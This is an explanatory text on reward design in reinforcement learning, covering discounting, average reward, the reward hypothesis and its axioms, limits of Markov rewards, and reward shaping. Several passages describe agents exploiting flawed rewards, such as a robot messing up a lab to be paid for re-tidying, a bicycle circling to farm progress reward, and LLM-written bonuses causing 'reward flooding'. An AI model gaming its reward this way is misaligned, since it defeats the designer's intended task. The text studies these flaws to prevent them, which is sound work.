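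An unknown hazard causes a different problem. Suppose the designer thinks the robot's chance of breaking is either 1% or 20% per step, with equal probability. The robot survives its first step with probability 0.895. If the designer uses that figure as the discount factor, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.4%. But the robot's chance of lasting 50 steps is about 30%, almost all of it from the case in which the hazard is low. Tannira and Bettencourt show more generally that averaging over uncertain hazards produces discount rates that fall with delay, often along a hyperbola. For tasks without an end, Naik and colleagues note that the ordinary hyperbolic weights add up to infinity, so the return may be infinite again.

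Designers often discount future reward because a lower discount factor, γ, makes learning easier, rather than because they value later reward less. Value iteration, for example, may need 44 rounds to reduce its error to a hundredth of its initial size at γ = 0.9, and 459 at γ = 0.99. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that the task should ideally determine the factor, but that agents using neural networks generally learn much more stably with a factor below 1, even when the objective includes no discounting.

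*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the best effective horizon varied widely between tasks. When agents had to collect 40 items scattered over a grid, horizons of 16 and 32 steps worked best, although the agents had up to 5,000 steps. In a grid of four rooms, with small rewards in each and one large reward, the best horizon was 128 steps.

The discount factor therefore helps define the agent's task and also affects how stable training is, and these two roles can conflict. Dewanto and Gallagher note that researchers often train agents on discounted reward but judge them by undiscounted totals, which suggests that discounting was never part of the intended objective. An engineer who lowers the factor to stabilise training can unintentionally change the task the agent is solving if the new value crosses a threshold like the 0.933 above.

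### Average reward

Boutilier and Puterman argue that for most process-oriented problems the designer cares about performance in the long run, and should therefore maximise the average reward per step. If E stands for the expected value, the average reward of a policy that starts in state s₀, also called its *gain*, is

g(s₀) = lim (1/n) E[R(s₀) + R(s₁) + … + R(sₙ₋₁)], as n grows without limit.

Option A has a gain of 1 and option B a gain of 2, however long B takes to start producing reward. The designer doesn't have to choose a discount factor, and the agent has no bias towards quick rewards. Boutilier and Puterman accept that a discount factor very close to 1 may lead to similar policies, but object that it makes the algorithms slow or numerically delicate.

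Multiplying a discounted return by 1 − γ gives a weighted average of the rewards, which approaches the gain as γ approaches 1. For option B this average is 2γ¹⁰, which is 0.70 at γ = 0.9, 1.81 at 0.99 and 1.98 at 0.999. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a critical discount factor above which the best policy no longer changes, and that policy also has the highest gain. The critical factor is 0.933 for the choice between A and B. Dewanto and Gallagher measured about 0.83 for a small navigation task, but they found that it changed with the number of states and the size of a reward, even among tasks of the same type. The critical factor is difficult to find even with a complete model, which an agent that is still learning doesn't have.

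Naik and colleagues also argue that discounting alone can't always rank policies in large problems. Under discounting, a policy is usually considered best if it has the highest value in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can use any policy, but a neural network can represent only some policies, and one of these may be better in the lab while another is better in the mailroom. The designer could weight each state by how often the policy visits it, but then the discount factor doesn't affect the ranking, which is the same as ranking by average reward. Weighting by the starting state would also rank the policies, but Naik and colleagues reject this because a robot that runs for years may never return to where it started. Their objection is strong for the office robot, but it doesn't apply to a task that always starts in the same place and soon ends.

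Average reward ignores anything that happens only a limited number of times. A policy that breaks every cup in the office during its first week and then works perfectly has the same average reward as one that works perfectly from the start. The measure is almost useless for goal-directed tasks, because once the agent reaches an absorbing goal with no further reward, its average tends to 0 whether it took four steps or four thousand. Mathematicians have refined the criterion to break ties between policies with the highest average reward in favor of those that collect more reward before settling into their long-run pattern.

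The designer can also treat a goal task as one that repeats, with the agent returning to the start each time it succeeds. Georgiev and colleagues show that this can change which route is best. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, a ten-step route incurs penalties totaling 4, and a five-step route incurs penalties totaling 6. For a single trip, the ten-step route is better because its total reward is 6 rather than 4. But if the agent repeats the trip forever, the five-step route is better because it averages 0.8 per step rather than 0.6. A designer who trains an agent on endless repetitions of a task that it will perform only once may therefore get the wrong route.

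### Choices that cannot be undone

Average reward is simplest when the agent can always recover from its choices. In Boutilier and Puterman's terms, a problem is *communicating* if, for any two states, some policy can take the agent from one to the other. The office problem is communicating because the robot can deliver any mail it picks up, replace any coffee it hands over, and clean the lab after it gets messy. The starting state then does not affect the best possible gain, since the agent can always reach a state where the best long-run pattern begins.

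Some choices are irreversible. Boutilier and Puterman mention a robot that goes down stairs it cannot climb, and an agent that breaks an egg. Suppose the robot can earn 2 per step upstairs and only 1 downstairs. The best gain is 2 if the robot starts upstairs and 1 if it starts downstairs, so the problem has no single best gain.

In a communicating problem, the designer can usually find the best gain by running value iteration without discounting. The algorithm stops once the values grow by almost the same amount per round in every state, and that amount is the best gain. With the stairs, the values upstairs keep rising by 2 per round and those downstairs by 1, so the algorithm never stops. The designer then needs a more complex method, such as separately solving each group of states that the agent cannot leave and combining the results.

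A designer therefore has to identify the type of problem before choosing a method. An older procedure examines the states one by one and may need about 160,000 steps for the office's 400 states. Boutilier and Puterman's version works with the facts that make up a state, such as location and tidiness, so it can treat many states at once. They used it to show in under 30 steps that the office problem is communicating, although they chose a favourable order for the steps.

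A robot's choice at the top of the stairs also depends heavily on how the designer adds up the rewards. Suppose going down brings a one-time reward of 20, but every later step then brings 1 instead of 2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the lost rewards are worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so the robot goes down for good. At γ = 0.99, they are worth 99, so it stays upstairs. Under average reward it also stays, however large the one-time reward. Staying is sensible if the robot will run for years. But if its owner plans to scrap it in fifteen steps, going down gains 20 and loses at most 15. Of these measures, only a finite horizon takes the scrapping date into account.

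## Can every goal be written as a reward?

So far, a reward could express almost every wish for the office robot once the designer had chosen the numbers and a way of adding them up. The exception was the lost letter, because no reward on the robot's states could distinguish it from a delivered one. In his *reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed that we can usefully describe every goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time.

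Researchers disagree about whether every goal can be written as a reward, partly because they mean different things by "goal". Some mean a ranking of courses of events, some a ranking of policies, and some a list of policies that somebody would accept.

### Four axioms about choice

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* starts from preferences over *histories*, which are finite sequences of *transitions*. Each transition consists of an observation and the action the agent then takes. Because an action can have several outcomes, the preferences must also rank lotteries, which assign probabilities to histories. The paper proves that a reward on single transitions can reproduce such a ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. Four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

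- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, a person prefers one or is indifferent. Somebody who would be equally happy with tea or coffee satisfies this. Somebody who has no view at all on whether a friend's wedding matters more than a job interview does not.
- *Transitivity*: a person who prefers coffee to tea and tea to water also prefers coffee to water.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third option into both sides doesn't change a preference. Somebody who prefers the train to the bus also prefers "train if the coin lands heads, stay at home if tails" to "bus if heads, stay at home if tails".
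- *Continuity*: there is always a break-even point. If a person prefers coffee to tea and tea to a burnt tongue, then at some probability a gamble between coffee and a burnt tongue is exactly as good as tea. Somebody who would accept no risk of death whatsoever for a better drink violates this axiom.

These four axioms are enough to give every history h a utility u(h), such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. They also yield a reward of a kind. At each transition t, the designer can pay the agent the amount by which t raises the utility of the history so far:

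r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But each one depends on everything that has happened, so after a year's work the office robot might need a year's records to calculate the reward for one more cup of coffee. Guaranteeing a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current transition, requires a fifth axiom.

### Temporal indifference

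Suppose a fair coin decides whether a person goes on holiday or to the dentist. Under one arrangement, heads means a day of waiting and then the holiday, and tails means the dentist at once. Under the other, heads means a day of waiting and then the dentist, and tails means the holiday at once. Both give an even chance of the holiday and an even chance of waiting, and they differ only in which event the waiting delays. In its simplest form, the fifth axiom requires the person to be indifferent between them.

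The general form, *temporal γ-indifference*, allows for discounting. Every transition t has a number γ(t) from 0 to 1. For any histories A and B, the person must be indifferent between these two lotteries:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

With γ(t) = 1 this is the fair coin. With γ(t) = 0.9 the probabilities are about 0.526 and 0.474, and the higher one goes to the delayed history to make up for the delay. In terms of utility, the axiom becomes

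u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

So what has just happened may shrink the difference in value between two futures, but it must shrink all such differences by the same factor and can never reverse which of two futures ranks higher.

Ordinary tastes often break this rule. Suppose someone values a coffee at 3 and a glass of water at 1, but prefers water after a first coffee, so that two coffees are worth 3.5 and a coffee followed by water is worth 4. If t is the first coffee, the left side of the equation is 3.5 − 4 = −0.5 and the right side is 2γ(t). The two sides are equal only if γ(t) = −0.25, which the axiom rules out.

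The theorem follows in one step. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t alone. The equation then becomes

u(t, A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A).

This is the *Markov reward theorem*. Applying it to each transition in turn gives a discounted return in which the discount factor may vary between transitions. A constant factor of 0.9 gives ordinary discounting, and a constant factor of 1 gives the undiscounted sum of rewards. If the factor is 0 when the agent hands over the coffee, nothing afterwards counts and the task is over. The same formula covers both goal-directed and process-oriented designs. For tasks without an end, under the paper's definition, one policy is better than another if its histories are better from some step onwards. This definition also covers average reward.

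### Tasks that no reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, define tasks mainly through behaviour. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to an agent, Bob, through a Markov reward. Alice can define her task as

- a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable;
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs undecided; or
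- a ranking of courses of events of a fixed length, which can include fallbacks such as reaching a halfway point if the goal is too far.

For each kind, they prove that some tasks have no matching reward. One counterexample has two states and two actions, and Alice accepts only the two policies that take a different action in each state. For instance, a robot might go back and forth between two doors and leave each one open or shut. The state records only which door the robot is at. Alice wants one door open and the other shut, but doesn't mind which is which.

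Suppose opening the first door adds x₁ to the return and shutting it adds x₂, while opening and shutting the second door add y₁ and y₂. The acceptable policies, which leave exactly one door open, have returns x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁. The unacceptable ones, which leave both doors open or both shut, have returns x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. Both pairs have the same total, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. The task violates temporal indifference because the better action at the second door depends on what the robot did at the first.

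Alice may also care what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. If two policies differ only in that state, no reward function can rank one above the other, because both lead to the same events. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* excludes such preferences by assumption, which seems reasonable for a designer who cares about outcomes.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a reward if there is one. For each acceptable policy, it calculates how often the policy visits each state, discounting later visits. The policy's return is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. The algorithm does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and better than these neighbours by the widest possible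 margin. If that margin is positive, the algorithm returns the rewards. If not, as with the two doors, it reports that none exist.

The researchers ran the algorithm on 200 random tasks per setting in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the tasks, and the share of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside specially built puzzles, although a random set of policies may not resemble anything a designer would ask for.

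### Balance, caution and a way back

If a task is to follow one particular policy, and that policy has one fixed action for each state, the designer can easily express it by rewarding the agent for taking those actions. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that agents in complicated environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. They therefore treat a task as a ranking of all policies, and prove that Markov rewards can't express most tasks of three kinds.

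*Multi-objective tasks* combine several rewards. Suppose one policy scores 10 for coffee and 0 for mail, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. A user who judges a policy by its worse score prefers the third. A weighted sum with both weights set to 1 gives the policies 10, 10 and 8. Unequal weights favor one of the first two, so the third never comes first. Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward matches a multi-objective ranking, then some weighted sum does too. Markov rewards therefore can't express a ranking by worst score, except in trivial cases.

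In *risk-sensitive tasks*, the user may prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has a higher expected value of 5.5. Economists often model such caution with a function that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root. The guaranteed reward is then worth √5 ≈ 2.24, and the gamble only ½√11 ≈ 1.66. But if the agent has already collected 100, the gamble is better, at ½(√111 + √100) ≈ 10.268 against √105 ≈ 10.247. The right action therefore depends on past reward, which is not part of the state. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, replacing one Markov reward with another cannot in general transform the return in this way. It can only rescale the return or add a constant.

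*Modal tasks* concern what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. One example is the instruction that a robot should always be able to return to where it started. In a building with stairs that the robot can go down but not up, the designer can express this instruction by penalizing every state at the bottom. In a building with a ramp, the same penalty would keep the robot away from places it could easily leave. The designer can write a suitable reward for each building, but no single reward expresses the instruction in all of them.

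### What a richer state can fix

The usual reply is that the state left out information the reward needs. If the state also records whether the other door is open, the designer can reward the robot whenever exactly one door is open. Similarly, if it records whether the user has the letter, the reward can distinguish delivering the letter from losing it. More generally, the designer can add a small machine to the state that tracks relevant past events. Designers also use this method to turn formulas about the order of events into rewards.

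If the state includes the reward collected so far, the cautious user's goal can be written as a reward equal to the square root of the total, given at the end. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, describe two drawbacks of such repairs. The agent receives nothing until the task is over, which slows learning, and it has to plan over many more states.

No amount of memory helps when the goal concerns probabilities across possible courses of events. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) discusses problems in which the agent maximises one expected total while keeping others within limits. Suppose the robot should make as many deliveries as possible with at most a 10% chance of a spill per day. A careful route makes 5 deliveries with a 5% chance of a spill, and a fast one makes 8 with a 20% chance. The careful route is better because only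 it meets the limit. Now suppose a coin toss keeps the robot at home half the time, with no deliveries or spills. The careful route then averages 2.5 deliveries with a 2.5% chance of a spill, and the fast route averages 4 with a 10% chance. Both now meet the limit, so the fast route is better. Mixing the same third option into both has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

Without the coin toss, the robot does best by taking the fast route on a random third of days. This averages 6 deliveries, with exactly a 10% chance of a spill. An ordinary reward never requires randomness, because at least one of the best policies always takes the same action in a given state. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) studies a wider class of goals that depend on how often a policy visits each state. A fixed reward can't express every such goal, but the paper recasts these goals as a game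 in which the reward changes in response to the policy.

| Goal | What stands in the way | Does a richer state help? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one door open | Temporal indifference | Yes, if it records the other door |
| Caution about the total reward | Temporal indifference | Yes, if it records the reward so far |
| Always being able to return | It isn't a preference over histories | Only if the designer knows the environment |
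| At most a 10% chance of a spill | Independence and continuity | No |
| Safety before everything else | Continuity | No |
| Outcomes that nobody can compare | Completeness | No |

### Are the axioms reasonable?

The last three rows count against rewards only if such goals make sense. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* defends independence with a weaker principle, *sequential consistency*, under which what is best after some history shouldn't depend on alternatives that didn't happen. The spill limit violates this principle. Before the coin toss, the robot plans to take the fast route if it has to work. Once it learns that it is working, that plan has a 20% chance of a spill, so it switches to the careful route, although the routes haven't changed. This is a good argument against a limit that the robot applies separately each morning. It is weaker for someone who runs a hundred robots and wants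 few spills overall, because the other robots' days do happen.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites the Allais paradox as evidence against the independence axiom. In one version, many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is equivalent to a 25% chance of facing the first and a 75% chance of getting nothing, so independence requires the same preference in both. Defenders reply that people's behaviour can depart from their goals, and that the theorem concerns goals that somebody can express rationally.

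Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also question completeness, since some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice can't be compared. They want designers to know what they give up by using rewards, not to stop using them. A robot that can do only one of two things still has to choose, so its reward function will rank the two even if the user never has.

Continuity is perhaps the easiest axiom to give up. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 result that, without continuity, a list of numbers in order of priority replaces the single utility. If one outcome is so bad that no benefit justifies any added chance of it, the list needs only two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the expected utility given safety. The second number only breaks ties. Unlike with the spill limit, some policy with a fixed action for each state is still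 best from every starting state, provided later rewards are discounted. The drawback is that the smallest reduction in risk outweighs any amount of coffee, so if moving is slightly risky and standing still is safe, the robot never moves. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals that allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice.

They also concede that a single number may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Suppose that whenever two policies differ in their probability of a bad outcome, they differ by at least 0.001, and that the robot can never gain more than 50 in reward by taking a risk. A penalty above 50,000 for the bad outcome then has the same effect as giving strict priority to avoiding it, but the designer has to know both figures to set that penalty.

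Hamidi and Deacon (2026) raise another objection, from biology, in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They argue that organisms evolved for different niches cannot be ranked against each other, which violates completeness, and that an animal's drives act as limits to stay within, which violates independence. They accept that a richer state can account for priorities that vary with circumstances. The point about limits also applies to robots, as the spills show. The point about niches seems less relevant, because a designer only has to rank what one robot might do.

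Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, defend using a single number in *Reward is enough* (2021). They propose that maximising reward could account for intelligence, a bolder claim than the reward hypothesis, and argue that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues, who recall Sutton telling them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem", reply that the best compromise may not be optimal under any weights, as with the policy that scored 4 and 4. Keeping the objectives separate also lets an agent adapt when people's priorities change, though it usually takes more computation. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further and proposes eliminating the reward function, partly because reward maximisation makes an agent's plans hard to interpret.

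Recent theory has mostly relaxed some axioms and kept others. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lets preferences depend on the whole history but still requires them to be complete and transitive. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) still derives a reward and a variable discount factor from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a condition that preferences stay consistent over time. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to sentences and preferences to their meaning. For instance, doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged. They list several ways of writing goals that express more than Markov rewards, including limits and strict priorities, and leave open which axioms a goal should satisfy.

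### Finding the reward

Even when a reward exists, the designer has to find it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* includes a procedure for building one from a user's preferences. The user sorts all single transitions, and each transition repeated twice, from worst to best. For each item, the procedure then searches for a lottery between the worst and best items that the user considers equally good. With 400 states and seven actions, the office has 2,800 transitions, which give about 5,600 items. Sorting them takes roughly 60,000 comparisons, and finding the lotteries takes more.

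Abel and colleagues' algorithm requires the transition probabilities and, for the simplest kind of task, a list of every acceptable policy. A designer who can list those policies has already done much of the planning. The designer also needs to know which environments the agent will work in. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them.

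Most designers therefore guess the reward values and adjust them. In work on reducing side effects, Vamplew and colleagues found that for some problems, an agent with a single reward was much harder and slower to tune for safe behavior than one with separate rewards. Learning the reward from people's choices avoids guessing, but Skalse and Abate point out that most such methods assume a Markov reward. If no Markov reward fits people's preferences, these methods still return the one that best matches the data, whereas Abel and colleagues' algorithm would report that none exists.

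## Should a goal be rewarded once, at every step, or for progress?

Even with a suitable reward, the designer has to decide when the agent receives it. "Reward the robot for a tidy lab" could mean a reward in every state where the lab is tidy, a single reward the first time it becomes tidy, or a reward only after someone has asked for a tidy lab. These rewards lead to different policies, and some of them make it worthwhile for the robot to mess up the lab.

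Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, write each of these meanings as a formula about the past. A formula can describe the current state and use operators such as *previously* (true one step ago), *once* (true now or at some earlier time) and *since* (true ever since some event). The robot receives the reward attached to a formula in every state where the formula is true. The formulas don't refer to the future, because the robot should earn its reward for what has happened.

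The table shows the value of five such formulas, each with a reward of 1, at a discount factor of 0.9. The lab has just become tidy for the first time. From then on, the robot either keeps it tidy or messes it up in one step and tidies it in the next, repeatedly.

| When the robot receives 1 | Formula in words | Keeps the lab tidy | Alternates |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every tidy state | Tidy | 10 | 5.26 |
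| Only the first time | Tidy, and not previously once tidy | 1 | 1 |
| At every step from the first tidy state on | Once tidy | 10 | 10 |
| After a break of at least five steps | Tidy, and not tidy in the last five steps | 1 | 1 |
| When the lab changes from untidy to tidy | Tidy, and previously not tidy | 1 | 5.26 |

If the robot is rewarded for each change, it gets 1 now, 0.81 two steps later, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26. It therefore earns about five times as much by wrecking the lab at every second step as by leaving it alone.

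The formula with the five-step break is meant to reward tidiness occasionally without encouraging the robot to maintain it constantly. But a robot that keeps the lab tidy never gets a second reward, because the lab was always tidy one step earlier. To earn another, it has to leave the lab untidy for five steps and then clean up. Repeating this cycle forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9⁶) ≈ 2.13, so the robot still has a reason to make a mess. To reward continued tidiness at intervals, a designer has to record when the robot last received the reward, instead of when the lab was last tidy.

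The formula "tidy, and once requested" rewards the robot in every tidy state after a single request, which can again add up to 10. Bacchus and colleagues therefore also give a formula that is true only in the first tidy state after the request. Other formulas add a deadline, and a designer can combine several of them to reward speed. If "coffee delivered within one step of the request", "within two steps" and "within three steps" each carry a reward of 1, the robot gets 3 for delivering in one step, 2 for two steps and 1 for three.

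### Giving the planner a memory

Most of these rewards depend on past events, so the state has to include some history, as it did for the two doors. In the office, the fact "a coffee request is open" is already such a record.

Bacchus and colleagues automate the search for what else to record. Their algorithm works backwards through a formula to determine what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now. For "only the first time", it finds a single yes-or-no fact, whether the lab has ever been tidy. The algorithm attaches such facts to the states as labels and keeps only the combinations that the agent can reach. The result is an ordinary MDP whose best policy is also best for the original problem. The robot updates the label each time it observes a new state.

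In one of their examples, the world has two facts, P and Q, and therefore four states. The robot earns a reward when Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. Always recording whether P was true at each of the last two steps would take 16 states, but 12 are enough. When Q is false, the robot can't earn the reward, so whether P was true two steps ago doesn't matter.

The number of states depends heavily on the formula. In the office, "only the first time" at most doubles the 400 states to 800. The five-step break needs a count of the steps since the lab was last tidy, with six possible values, so there may be 2,400 states. If a reward depends on whether mail was waiting exactly ten steps ago, the robot has to remember ten yes-or-no answers, which makes 1,024 possible labels and up to 409,600 states. No algorithm can avoid this growth when the best policy depends on all ten answers.

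### How much repeated payment is worth

Paying at every step can upset the balance between chores even if the robot never makes a mess on purpose. Suppose the designer thinks that a coffee delivery matters five times as much as a tidy lab, and writes a reward of 5 for delivering coffee and 1 for every state in which the lab is tidy. Each chore takes three steps, the robot can do them in either order, and the lab stays tidy once it is clean. The returns are

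- lab first: 0.9³ × 10 + 0.9⁶ × 5 ≈ 9.95;
- coffee first: 0.9³ × 5 + 0.9⁶ × 10 ≈ 8.96.

The robot cleans while the user waits. If the designer had rewarded the tidy lab only once, the return would have been 3.39 for cleaning first and 4.18 for coffee first, so the coffee would have come first.

The designer could instead keep rewarding the agent at every step but reduce the reward to 0.1, so that a lab that stays tidy forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. This works only if the lab does stay tidy and the discount factor remains 0.9. If the lab has a 20% chance of getting messy at each step, one cleaning is worth only 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.36. If an engineer raises the discount factor to 0.99, a lab that stays tidy is worth 10 again.

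### Penalties for what is not done

Boutilier and Puterman's preferred remedy is to penalize unmet objectives. If a robot receives −1 in every untidy state, it gets 0 for keeping the lab tidy, about −4.74 for alternating between tidy and untidy states, and −10 for never cleaning an untidy lab, so it no longer gains by making a mess.

Penalties also determine which of the two chores the robot does first. With a reward of −5 for each step that a coffee request is open, three extra steps of waiting for coffee add five times the penalty of three extra steps of mess, so the robot delivers the coffee first.

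The remedy works because it scores both chores at every step, not because it uses penalties. In the endless office task, a penalty of 1 for an untidy lab is the same as a reward of 1 for a tidy lab with 1 subtracted in every state. At a discount factor of 0.9, the subtraction lowers every return by exactly 10, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A reward of 5 for every step without an open request would have worked just as well.

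When a task can end, however, the sign of the rewards matters. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding the same constant to every reward can then change the best policy. The constant adds up to more over a long episode than over a short one.

Suppose a robot in a maze gets −1 per step until the task ends. The exit is 30 steps away and brings a bonus of 20. There is also a dead end three steps away, a hole from which the robot can't climb out, and falling into it ends the task too. Without discounting, the two routes return

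- exit: 20 − 30 = −10;
- hole: −3.

The designer meant the penalty to make the robot hurry, but the best policy is to head straight for the hole, because that is the quickest way to stop incurring the penalty.

A bonus above 27 would make the exit better, but from a starting point 50 steps away, the bonus would have to exceed 47. Discounting raises the required bonus further because the bonus arrives late. At a discount factor of 0.9, even the 30-step route needs a bonus of about 146. Alternatively, the designer could set the penalty for falling into the hole above 7, which is easy if they know the hole is there.

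Positive rewards at every step cause the opposite problem, because the agent can gain by delaying the end of the task. A designer might give a one-time reward of 0.2 for picking up a key that opens the way to a goal worth 1. If the agent instead gets 0.2 for every step it holds the key, it earns 1.2 in six steps, more than the goal is worth. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, note that a one-time bonus avoids this accumulation but can still change which route is best. For example, the agent may take a detour to collect the bonus.

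In one study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote such bonuses for small grid worlds. One of the two most common faults was called reward flooding, and the test for it was whether agents collected high rewards but rarely completed the task. On a grid with lava, agents trained without extra rewards succeeded in 64% of episodes, compared with 38% for agents trained on rewards that the language model wrote in one attempt. The language model could have avoided giving the same bonus repeatedly, because its reward functions could store information from one step to the next. The agents saw only a seven-by-seven patch of the grid, so they couldn't see whether a one-time bonus was still available.

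On a harder task with a key and a door, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without extra rewards and 97.6% of the time after the language model had revised its reward using results from short training runs. In control experiments, much of this improvement came from simply telling the language model about typical faults.

### The bicycle that went in circles

Designers reward progress because an agent that learns by trial and error has to reach the goal at least once before it can learn from a reward for reaching it. In the key-and-door task, random actions may almost never get that far. Adding rewards to guide a learner is called *shaping*, a term from behavioural psychology.

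Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe a well-known early failure in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and steer it to a target a kilometre away. Klassen's (2016) lecture on shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account of the first experiments, which rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

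The bicycle is rewarded for getting closer to the target during about half of each lap and isn't penalised for moving away during the other half. One lap of a circle with a radius of 50 metres includes about 100 metres of rewarded progress. If the reward is proportional to progress, ten laps earn as much as riding the whole kilometre, and the agent can keep circling to earn more.

According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024), newer algorithms learn to balance the bicycle and reach the target without any shaping, but the flaw in the reward is still easy to reproduce. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) gave agents a bonus whenever they got closer to a goal and no penalty for moving away. The agents had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through a gap in a line of wall or lava, and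 none of 20 training runs produced an agent that could. Stepping back and forth between two squares, including the necessary turns, earned about 2 in discounted bonuses, while the reward for reaching the goal was always below 1.

### Making progress rewards cancel out

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way of rewarding progress that an agent can't exploit by going in circles. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is a rough estimate of how good the state is. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

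F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is *potential-based shaping*. Suppose an untidy lab has a potential of 0 and a tidy one has a potential of 1. With γ = 0.9, the extra rewards are

- tidying the lab: 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9;
- messing it up: 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1;
- keeping it tidy: 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1;
- leaving it untidy: 0.

If the robot tidies the lab and then messes it up, it gains 0.9 on the first step and loses 1 on the second. Discounting reduces that loss to 0.9, so the cycle earns nothing. If the designer had left out γ and rewarded the change in potential, each cycle would have earned 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

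A robot that tidies the lab and keeps it tidy also gains nothing overall from the shaping. It earns 0.9 for tidying and then loses 0.1 at every later step, and the discounted losses add up to 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9. The shaping reward is an early hint that tidying is a good idea, but because the later losses cancel it, any lasting reason to tidy has to come from the ordinary reward.

The same thing happens in every task. Along a course of events s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

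[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, each time multiplied by γ, so it cancels. So do the potentials of all later states except the last. After n steps, what remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the task goes on forever and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero. The shaping then changes every policy's return by −Φ(s₀), so the best policies remain the best and nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

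Klassen illustrates the effect with a bicycle that loses 1 for every step and gets 100 at the goal. If each step forward also earns a bonus of 3, one step forward and one step back earn 2 − 1 = 1, so a bicycle that repeats this forever can earn more than any trip to the goal. If the bonus instead comes from potentials that rise by 3 per position, with no discounting, each step back loses an extra 3. The two steps then total −2, the same as with no shaping.

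### The theorem's conditions

The proof requires the potential to depend only on the state, and the shaping formula to use the same discount factor as the agent's return. It also requires that a task without discounting is certain to end under every policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the theory and adds a condition from later work. In tasks that end, the leftover term for the last state must not depend on what the agent did. Designers normally ensure this by giving every final state a potential of 0.

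The maze with the hole shows what this condition does. Let the potential of each square be minus its distance from the exit, so that the start has a potential of −30. If the exit and the hole both have a potential of 0, shaping adds 30 to either route. The exit route now returns 20 and the hole route 27, so the hole is still better by 7. If the designer forgets the condition and gives the hole a potential of −27 because it is 27 steps from the exit, the hole route gains only 3 and returns 0, so the robot goes to the exit. The mistake helps here, but only by changing the task, because it adds a hidden penalty of 27 for the hole. Müller and Kudenko conclude more generally that potential-based shaping can't create an incentive to finish at the goal, which has to come from the ordinary reward.

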